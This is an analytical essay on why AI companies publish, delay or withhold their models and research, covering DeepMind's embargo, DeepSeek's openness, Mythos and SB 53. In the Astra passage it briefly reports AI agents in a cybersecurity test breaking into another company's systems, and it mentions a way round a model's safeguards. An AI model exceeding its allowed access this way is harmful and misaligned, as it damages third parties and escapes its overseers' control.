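where $\gamma$ is the scientist's ability and $\beta_0$ is what a unit of ability is worth to an ordinary employer. $S$ is 1 if the employer takes part in open science and 0 if it does not. Taking part may make scientists more productive, perhaps because they hear of outside discoveries sooner. $\beta_s$ is that gain, and $\phi$ is the share of it that goes to the scientist. $\alpha_s$ is how much scientists value open science for its own sake. Stern's result implies that $\alpha_s$ is larger than $\phi\beta_s$, so the wage falls when $S$ goes from 0 to 1. Ability multiplies the whole bracket, so the model predicts the largest discount for the best scientists.

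The sample was small and the three measures of freedom tended to go together, so the study provides little evidence about whether the biologists accepted lower pay to publish or to choose their own projects. They may also have wanted to publish because it would help them get their next job.

Later work found that scientists differ greatly in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how they would trade publishing against pay. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing without any extra pay, while some others would hardly have given it up for any amount. Candidates who thought themselves very able or had trained at top institutions wanted more pay to give it up.

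This matters for AI companies because they compete hardest for those researchers. A ban on publishing might matter little to most of a company's staff but still put off a few researchers it badly wants. However, Sauermann and Roach found that these researchers cost more to hire even when the job allowed them to publish.

### How AI researchers have chosen

Publishing helps AI researchers get hired by big technology companies, where they then publish less. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer science researchers. To separate the effect of a paper from the quality of its author, they compared people whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar people whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one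 to three years. They estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science, because researchers publish less after moving to these firms.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to their employment records. After moving permanently from universities to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed far more patent applications that were granted. Their earnings rose by 63% compared with those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. By 2019, industry employed 68% of the researchers but produced 32% of the papers.

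Top researchers now earn far more in industry than in universities. After inflation, earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in universities they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. A researcher at that level who chose a university for its academic freedom would give up about $1.5 million a year.

AI researchers may still care about publishing. They also move to companies for the compute, which universities can't match, and some may have regretted publishing less, but large numbers of them have accepted it. The figures end by 2021, when the big companies still published quite freely, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the stricter secrecy that came later.

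### Did secrecy cost DeepMind its researchers?

Google DeepMind offers a possible test because it tightened its publication rules while competing fiercely for staff. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. In August 2026, the British firm Zeki Data analysed public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports the results in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

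In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki recorded no steeper drop for a major AI company in any region. Zeki's researchers say the publication rules "may have" weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

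DeepMind's share of hiring in the region would have fallen a good deal even if the company had changed nothing. According to Nolan, research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. At that rate, if a company kept hiring the same number of people, its share would drop from 49% to about 26% in three years. This estimate is rough because the growth rate isn't specific to the region, but it suggests that new competitors account for much of the decline.

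The comparison with other companies makes the publication theory look weaker still:

| Company | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Share of the people who left DeepMind in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |

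Anthropic has the best ratio by far, though it keeps the methods behind its models' abilities largely private. It publishes a lot of safety research, which may satisfy some researchers. But if people were leaving DeepMind mainly because they couldn't publish their methods, Anthropic and OpenAI would be odd choices.

Anthropic's ratio partly reflects how fast it is growing. A company that grows its staff by 152% in a year and hires 22 people for each one who leaves must be losing about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start. If it lost staff at that rate but grew by only 27%, like DeepMind, its ratio would be just under 5. So growth may explain most of the gap between 22 and 2, although Anthropic would still have the higher ratio.

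The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures: aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. An earlier article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), adds burnout from 60-hour weeks and complaints about absent leadership. It also describes a dispute over a Pentagon contract, which the safety researcher Alex Turner gave as his reason for resigning. Google replied that people move between technology companies all the time, and it disputed some of the complaints about leadership.

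The turn to products is harder to separate from the publication rules, since both followed from Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Economists would expect this to cost Google something even if it had left its publication rules alone. In a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein that Williams presents, a company that directs its scientists' work has to pay them a premium of

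$$(1-\alpha)z$$

over what they would accept if they could choose for themselves. Here $z$ is how much they dislike working on something they would not have chosen, and $1-\alpha$ is the chance of having to. If $z$ is $200,000 a year and the chance rises from 10% to 50%, the premium rises from $20,000 to $100,000. A company that doesn't raise its pay to match will lose people.

The embargo was aimed at generative AI, so comparing fields may show whether the rules themselves had an effect. In the past year, 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Robotics and machine learning for science made up a larger share of joiners than of leavers. That fits the theory that the rules drove people away, but rivals also offer the most money to language-model specialists. And because about two people joined for each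 one who left, DeepMind probably still gained such specialists overall.

DeepMind's paper on the protein model AlphaFold2 named 29 authors. Thirteen have left, but losing the freedom to choose their projects seems a likelier reason than being unable to publish. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects during the preceding year, and the embargo was hardly meant to cover work like AlphaFold2.

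The publication rules therefore probably played a small part in most departures. They may have mattered more to the minority who, like some respondents in Sauermann and Roach's survey, put a very high price on being able to publish. Some of DeepMind's best-known researchers, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left to start their own companies, where they could set the rules themselves. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing researchers whose papers DeepMind held back with similar colleagues whose papers it didn't, and nobody has published such a comparison.

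Publishing can also make it harder to keep staff. If an accepted paper raises an author's chance of moving to a top firm, a company that lets its researchers publish advertises them to competitors. John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which DeepMind had described in detail, and then left for Anthropic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems aware of this risk. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he avoids glorifying individual researchers and repeatedly tells investors that the company consists of "regular people" who work well together.

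### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

Liang explained his reasons for openness in an interview in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. ChinaTalk published an English translation of the interview, *Deepseek*. His main argument was that secrecy gives a company little advantage because "moats created by closed source are temporary", and even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned to innovate, which rivals couldn't copy.

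He also said that publishing papers and releasing models "do not cost us anything". In his view, engineers feel accomplished when others build on their work, and a company that shares its work earns respect. He called openness more of a cultural act than a commercial one.

DeepSeek earned that respect with V2, a model it released in May 2024. The accompanying paper explained a new design that cut part of the model's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. The chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it might be the best paper of the year, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used its training setup for his own models. Liang said that everyone on the V2 team was local and that DeepSeek's staff were mostly recent graduates and advanced doctoral students. A reputation for original research was probably more useful to a company that recruited this way than to one that could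 offer the highest pay.

Liang also had a long-term commercial aim. He wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research. He also argued that Chinese chip makers struggled because they lacked a technical community and got their information second-hand. An open model helps with this because chip makers can test and tune their hardware on it directly. By 2026, DeepSeek had helped Huawei and other Chinese companies make their chips better at running powerful models, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

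Outsiders can also improve a published method. After DeepSeek published GRPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua University improved how well it trains models and released their changes, which DeepSeek could then use for free.

The claim that a company loses nothing by being open was nearly true for DeepSeek in 2024. A hedge fund that Liang had founded paid for its research, so it didn't depend on selling access to its models. It was also behind the best foreign companies. Liang estimated that Chinese companies needed about four times as much compute as those companies did, twice as much because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because of less efficient use of data. A company in that position reveals relatively little that the leader doesn't already know. OpenAI had a method nobody else had and paying customers it could lose, so it would have given up far more by publishing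 how it trained o1.

### Making money from a free model

DeepSeek's costs have since grown. In June 2026 it completed its first outside fundraising, worth more than $7.4 billion, and some investors pressed it to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint. Liang promised them that DeepSeek would keep developing open models. He can probably keep that promise for some time, because he invested about $3 billion himself and still controls the company, and the other investors can't sell their stakes for five years.

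An apparent transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked in July. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays a Chinese press account of the transcript, in which he says that DeepSeek is likely to keep its most advanced models open and can make money while doing so. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it, though *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) mentions separate reporting of his pledge to stay open. The leak reportedly annoyed Liang so much that he suspended the next round of fundraising.

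DeepSeek can give R1 away and still sell access to it because a large model is expensive to run. Any company may download R1 and use it for free, but it then needs many costly chips and people to maintain them. Many prefer to pay DeepSeek for each request. In early 2025 DeepSeek calculated that R1 could bring in $562,027 on an average day, 545% more than it cost to run. In the transcript, Liang hopes for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026.

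Two remarks in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* help explain why Liang doesn't see secrecy as the way to get rich. He expects no company to make very high profits from large models for long, because so many companies can build them, differing only in time and cost. He also says that DeepSeek builds its models first to speed up its own research and second to be useful to everyone else. Someone who believes both would expect to lose little by releasing the weights, but openness would cost DeepSeek much more if he turned out to be wrong about profits.

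### The companies that followed, and Meta's changes of mind

R1's success persuaded several Chinese competitors to open their models. According to Epoch AI, Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5. A company would have struggled to sell a model no better than a free one. This openness may not last, however. By April 2026 Alibaba, which had released many open Qwen models, was showing signs of moving towards closed releases.

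Meta has changed its position on openness more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and let Meta benefit from improvements that outsiders make. Meta's main income came from advertising, so it could give a model away without losing that income. Free models also made it harder for competitors to sell access to theirs.

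According to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large open-weight model, in favour of a closed one. Later reports said that Meta's next-generation model, code-named Avocado, would be closed. In April 2026 Meta apparently planned to offer open versions "eventually".

That summer, Zuckerberg defended Meta's freedom to learn from other companies' models through distillation, which doesn't require Meta to release its own. By August, Meta's best model ranked above Google's on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Nolan's article on DeepMind's troubles. According to Sebastian Raschka, the best American open-weight model in early December came from Amazon, so Meta had not released the weights of an equally good model.

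The simplest explanation is that Meta favours openness when it is behind and reconsiders when it hopes to lead. The privacy and safety arguments in Zuckerberg's essay were no stronger or weaker in 2026 than in 2024, but Meta's spending on its models had changed, as had the amount it might earn from a good one. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, since Meta has not published its internal reasoning.

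A company that is behind may still withhold its research, though. Google trailed several rivals in the summer of 2026, yet it had restricted its publications to catch up. It has search and cloud businesses to protect and can reach a huge number of people even with a mediocre model, so it needs the attention from a free release less than DeepSeek did.

### Getting the credit without giving away the method

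A company can avoid much of this dilemma by publishing what its model has done instead of how it trained the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its AI had generated. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. In a post about the release called *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

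Mathematics suits this strategy unusually well because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, without having to trust OpenAI or know how it trained the model. OpenAI also supplied a version of the Unique Games proof for Lean, a program that verifies each step mechanically. By contrast, other researchers can confirm a claim about a new training method only by trying the method themselves, and they need its details to do that.

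The proofs probably gave rivals little help. They showed that a model could do such work, which may have encouraged others to try, just as o1 encouraged others in 2024. But a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to it, and a few hundred proofs make a small training set. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, student models that learned from answers alone improved slightly or got worse.

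OpenAI's exam scores for o1 had worked in a similar way but brought the company less lasting credit, because competitors matched them within months and high scores on an old exam were then no longer impressive. A company that is first to prove a theorem keeps the credit for being first, even if every rival could prove it a year later.

This kind of prestige belongs mostly to the company. A mathematician can study the proof and admire OpenAI, but the researcher who found a better way to reward the model has nothing to show a future employer. For the people in Sauermann and Roach's survey who wanted recognition from their peers, a famous employer may be a poor substitute for a paper with their own name on it. Without such a paper, they may also be harder for competitors to find, which their employer is unlikely to mind.

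## Why companies withhold or delay their advances

In 2019 OpenAI explained how it had built the language model GPT-2 but would not release the full model. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 but would not explain how it had built the model. Withholding a model stops people from using it, while withholding a paper makes the method harder for competitors to copy. Companies cite safety for both, though it is usually a better reason to withhold a model than a paper.

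| Model | Who could use it at first | What the company published about its method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Nobody outside OpenAI, except for a much smaller version | A paper, without the training code or data |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Paying customers | Almost nothing |
| R1 (January 2025) | Anyone | Most of the recipe |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 50 partner organisations | Almost nothing |

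### How OpenAI stopped explaining its models

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released only a paper and a model about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

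OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps allowed time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, OpenAI also considered how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size version. The delay lasted partly because some developers, including the AI company Hugging Face, had chosen a similar staged approach.

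When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Until then the public had only had the smaller versions, so this doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary. But OpenAI had offered little evidence of danger. In February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

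OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, but by 2023 it had ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons were "self evident", as quoted on downes.ca.

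A few weeks later, an interviewer at Stanford asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or for money (Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023)). In the clip published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, he answers that models were not yet capable enough for safety to drive such decisions. He said the field was "in the competitive phase", though he expected safety to become the reason as models improved. So by its chief scientist's account, OpenAI kept GPT-4's method secret mainly to stay ahead of competitors.

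### DeepMind's embargo

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. By 2025 Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Google DeepMind had made its rules for publishing research stricter. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report on the rules, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

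According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, after which teams working on Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. Some scientists gave the rules as a direct reason for leaving, though the rules probably explain few of DeepMind's departures.

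A six-month embargo gives a company fairly modest protection. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute. Other scientists still get the paper after the delay. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would stifle innovation, but that seems more likely for papers DeepMind never publishes than for those it delays.

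Some of those papers contained no methods a rival could use to train a better model. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily adds that DeepMind wanted to avoid looking hostile. Customers could have used the findings, and OpenAI could have fixed the weaknesses, so the public lost useful information while Google mostly protected its image.

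### Models that the public can't use

A company can withhold a paper and still sell the model, but it loses sales if it withholds the model itself. Anthropic has done the latter more than once. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI started one anyway, and Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences".

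Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos Preview was more deliberate. The company had planned to release the model in February 2026 but put off wide access for four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #162* that the model's existence leaked while Anthropic was still keeping it internal. In April Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so they could repair their software first.

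Anthropic itself could use Mythos throughout this time. Buck Shlegeris notes that it published its test results about a month after internal deployment began, so outsiders had some idea of what the model could do, but they learned much less about how Anthropic had made it. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic credits the gains it could identify to human researchers and says it can't substantiate this publicly because the details are "research-sensitive", though it gave outside reviewers more information. So Anthropic withheld the model for safety and the method at least partly for competitive reasons.

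OpenAI delayed its Astra model in the summer of 2026 after concluding that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it needed safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model with such skills could do damage without any malicious user. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from hackers who would misuse it, but doesn't by itself stop the model from causing harm. Agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had already broken into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs until late August.

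By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays".

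Those delays came eleven days after Anthropic listed on the stock market, when its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google, whose models were already behind, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed that date and another in mid-July, as Fortune (2026) reports. A company that expects a large loss or has fallen behind its rivals has strong reasons to release whatever it has.

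The pause may not have hurt Anthropic much at first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic had released updated versions of its best models on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. The pause will be harder on Anthropic if a competitor releases something clearly better before it ends.

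The four-month delay to Mythos is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but Anthropic's hurry to release the model in June suggests that it expected to lose something by waiting.

### The release decision as a simple calculation

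Suppose a company has found a new training method and keeps it entirely to itself. Each month, there is a chance $p$ that some rival finds the same method. The chance that this first happens in month $k$ is $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, so the company can expect to have the method to itself for

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

months.

| Monthly chance that a rival finds the method | Expected exclusive period | Chance it is still exclusive after 6 months | Chance it is still exclusive after 10 months |
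|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 74% | 60% |
| 10% | 10 months | 53% | 35% |
| 30% | 3.3 months | 12% | 3% |

If the company thinks the chance is 30%, it expects to lose about three months of exclusivity by releasing at once, but if the true chance is 5%, it is giving up 20 months. A company that overrates its rivals will therefore release too readily.

This fits Ryan Greenblatt's account of o1, in which OpenAI overrated its rivals. None of them released an equivalent in the ten months before o1 came out. If the chance of a rival doing so had been 30% each month, there would have been only a 3% chance of ten months without a release, compared with 60% if the monthly chance had been 5%. The lack of a release should therefore have moved OpenAI's estimate a long way towards the lower figure.

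However, OpenAI couldn't observe this directly. A rival that had found the method in January might also have kept quiet until it had a product. A company that hides its own work has good reason to suspect others of doing the same, so it can infer much less from their silence.

The chance $p$ is also easy to misjudge because it covers all the rivals together. If seven companies work independently and each has a 5% chance of finding the method in a given month, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 30%. OpenAI's rivals probably weren't working independently in o1's case, since they had all heard the same rumours and many seem to have shared the same doubts. A company that treats such rivals as independent will expect to lose its lead much sooner than it actually does.

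DeepMind's embargo looks sensible for a method that rivals are likely to find soon. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each month, Google has only a one-in-eight chance of still having it to itself when the paper comes out, so publication usually reveals nothing new. If the monthly chance is 5%, Google would still be the only company with the method in about three cases out of four. A single fixed delay therefore suits ordinary improvements much better than rare breakthroughs, which may be why some papers never come out.

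The calculation leaves out several practical factors. Releasing a product raises $p$, because rivals can now see that the method works, but it doesn't end the exclusive period immediately. If $p$ rises to 50%, the company can still expect two more months alone, so releasing shortens its expected exclusive period by 18 months rather than 20. If it had believed $p$ was 30% before the release, it would have expected to lose only 1.3 months.

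Holding a model back also loses revenue, and this loss can outweigh everything else. Suppose the 18 extra months are worth $20 million each, or $360 million in total, because the company can use the method to speed up its own research. If releasing the model would bring in an average of $50 million a month, even after rivals catch up, waiting 20 months would lose $1 billion. In that case, the company should release the model even though its rivals are far behind. The same may have been true of o1, which OpenAI released while it was trying to raise money.

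A company can get most of the revenue and keep some of the lead by selling the model without publishing the recipe, as OpenAI did. A company may also release early for the prestige. $p$ rarely stays constant. It may rise even without a leak as rivals' base models become good enough for the method to work, so a company that waits for a better moment may miss it.

### The case for withholding on safety grounds

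The argument for delaying Mythos is fairly concrete. A hacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders need time to find and fix many, so if both get the model on the same day, the hacker may well be faster. Giving it to defenders first lets them use it to find and fix flaws before hackers have it. *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's documentation, compares the decision with OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what the model might do, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos had found.

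Safety is a less direct reason to withhold a method. A company can monitor a model on its own servers, block some requests and improve the filters, but it can't recall a training recipe once it is public. Anyone with enough compute could then use the recipe to build a model without safeguards. Amodei worries about distilled copies for the same reason, though according to the iXBT article he doesn't regard them as a serious commercial threat to Anthropic.

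Publishing can also speed up everyone's work. The release of o1 led at least one competitor to change its whole research agenda. For someone who thinks society needs more time to prepare for powerful AI, keeping a method secret for an extra year provides another year to prepare. But this argument requires the company that has the method to be careful with it and to slow down too. If the company uses its lead to go faster, secrecy changes who builds powerful AI first without giving society more time.

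Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to agree to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. Anthropic argued in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). A company that can't see what its rivals are doing may overestimate their progress and race to keep up.

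### Could safety be a cover story?

The suspicion is reasonable because the same decision often serves both safety and commercial interests. OpenAI gave both reasons for GPT-4's secrecy, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each had mattered until Sutskever more or less explained. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether "most dangerous" has become a way to advertise a model as the most powerful, and whether companies talk about danger because they lack the chips to serve the public.

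There is some evidence that Anthropic was short of compute. In the week it announced Mythos, it stopped subscribers from using Claude through certain outside agent programs, and the manager responsible said the company had to manage its capacity. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Claude's website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, and concludes that scarce compute probably helped shape the decision to withhold Mythos. A very large model would have made the shortage worse. The shortage doesn't rule out that the model was also dangerous.

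Tech Trenches complains more broadly that AI companies' warnings keep appearing near product launches or fundraising. Its author admits that he can't prove the timing was deliberate. These companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any announcement would fall near one. His stronger point, about the November delay, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. He does believe that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

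Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's account of Mythos, partly because the world's biggest technology and security companies had agreed to take part and would have noticed if the model couldn't do what Anthropic described. Their participation is good evidence that the ability was real, but weaker evidence of its scale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had not reported Mythos's false alarm rate or compared the model with the standard tools for finding flaws in code.

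One test of a safety claim is whether the company shares the information with people who could use it for safety but are unlikely to pass it to competitors. Anthropic did this to some extent by telling outside reviewers more about the advance behind Mythos. DeepMind's suppression of unflattering results would fail this test, though it did not claim safety as the reason. A safety motive is also easier to believe when a company withholds a finished model, because it gives up sales. A company usually loses little by withholding a paper, and doing so helps it compete.

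### Who can use and check a secret advance

A company that restricts a powerful model can still use it, as can any partners it chooses. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) agrees with critics that companies like Anthropic are centralising AI and keeping the best models for themselves, but he thinks the danger justified it for Mythos. Most of the named partners with access to Mythos were already among the largest companies in the world. A small software firm with the same vulnerabilities had to wait for those partners to share their fixes, or for Anthropic to widen access.

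The concern grows if a model can help with AI research. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of development. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call and added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by ordinary customers, but it would not slow development, and it would widen the gap between what companies can do and what everyone else knows about. Shlegeris worries that the public might hear about important safety decisions only after they are irreversible.

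Shlegeris also points out that training a model to write acceptable answers might affect how it writes its reasoning, even if the company never trains the chain of thought directly, since the same weights produce both. He would like to know how strong this effect is in today's best models. A company could report that without revealing its practice tasks or the settings that make its models good at mathematics, so it could keep its training recipe secret and still share some facts about safety.

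Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap. METR, which tests advanced AI, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, although that is still better than having only Anthropic's judgment.

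Employees could warn the public, but some have signed contracts that discourage it. In autumn 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested about a clause that banned them for life from criticising the company. British law already overrides such clauses for certain disclosures in the public interest, but one employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable clause can still intimidate people. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google has stopped applying the ban to new staff after they leave. Google also told employees that it would not enforce the clause against leavers, but it has not changed existing contracts.

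Governments may also restrict a model with little explanation. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. According to Sherwood News, Anthropic responded by turning the models off for everyone. It said officials had cited national security and described a possible way round Fable's safeguards, but had given few details. Customers therefore could not judge whether the order was justified.

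### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

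SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public can use it. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so other researchers and the press can't use that law to get them. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, which may matter more than the summaries when a company has assessed a risk badly.

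A company can leave trade secrets out of the documents it publishes. The law doesn't require it to reveal its training recipe, practice tasks or reasoning traces, or to announce that it has found a much better method. Mowshowitz doubts that companies will put much into documents they write only to comply. Anthropic prepared a separate framework for SB 53 in addition to the policy it had already written for itself. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company may write one version to comply with the law and follow another.

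The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose more about training, but mostly in private. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it trained the model, give that documentation to the AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, though the scope of this duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives the example of OpenAI, which did not report one incident in 2026 and has not said whether it reported another. It is also less clear how the Act applies to a model that a company never offers to anyone else.

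Anthropic has proposed stricter federal rules. In June 2026 it suggested that developers publish risk reports at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. In November he asked for mandatory risk assessments to cover models used internally. But in a draft bill leaked in October, Anthropic had proposed overriding state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, according to Tech Trenches. Critics said this would weaken parts of SB 53, and Anthropic said it would revise the wording. Amodei later wrote an essay opposing broad limits on state laws.

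None of these rules would have revealed OpenAI's reasoning method in 2024. If SB 53 had been in force and the early models had been large enough for it to apply, California officials might have received three confidential summaries in the ten months before o1's release. The summaries would have covered any catastrophic risks OpenAI had assessed, but they would not have had to explain how it trained the models, and OpenAI's rivals would not have seen them.
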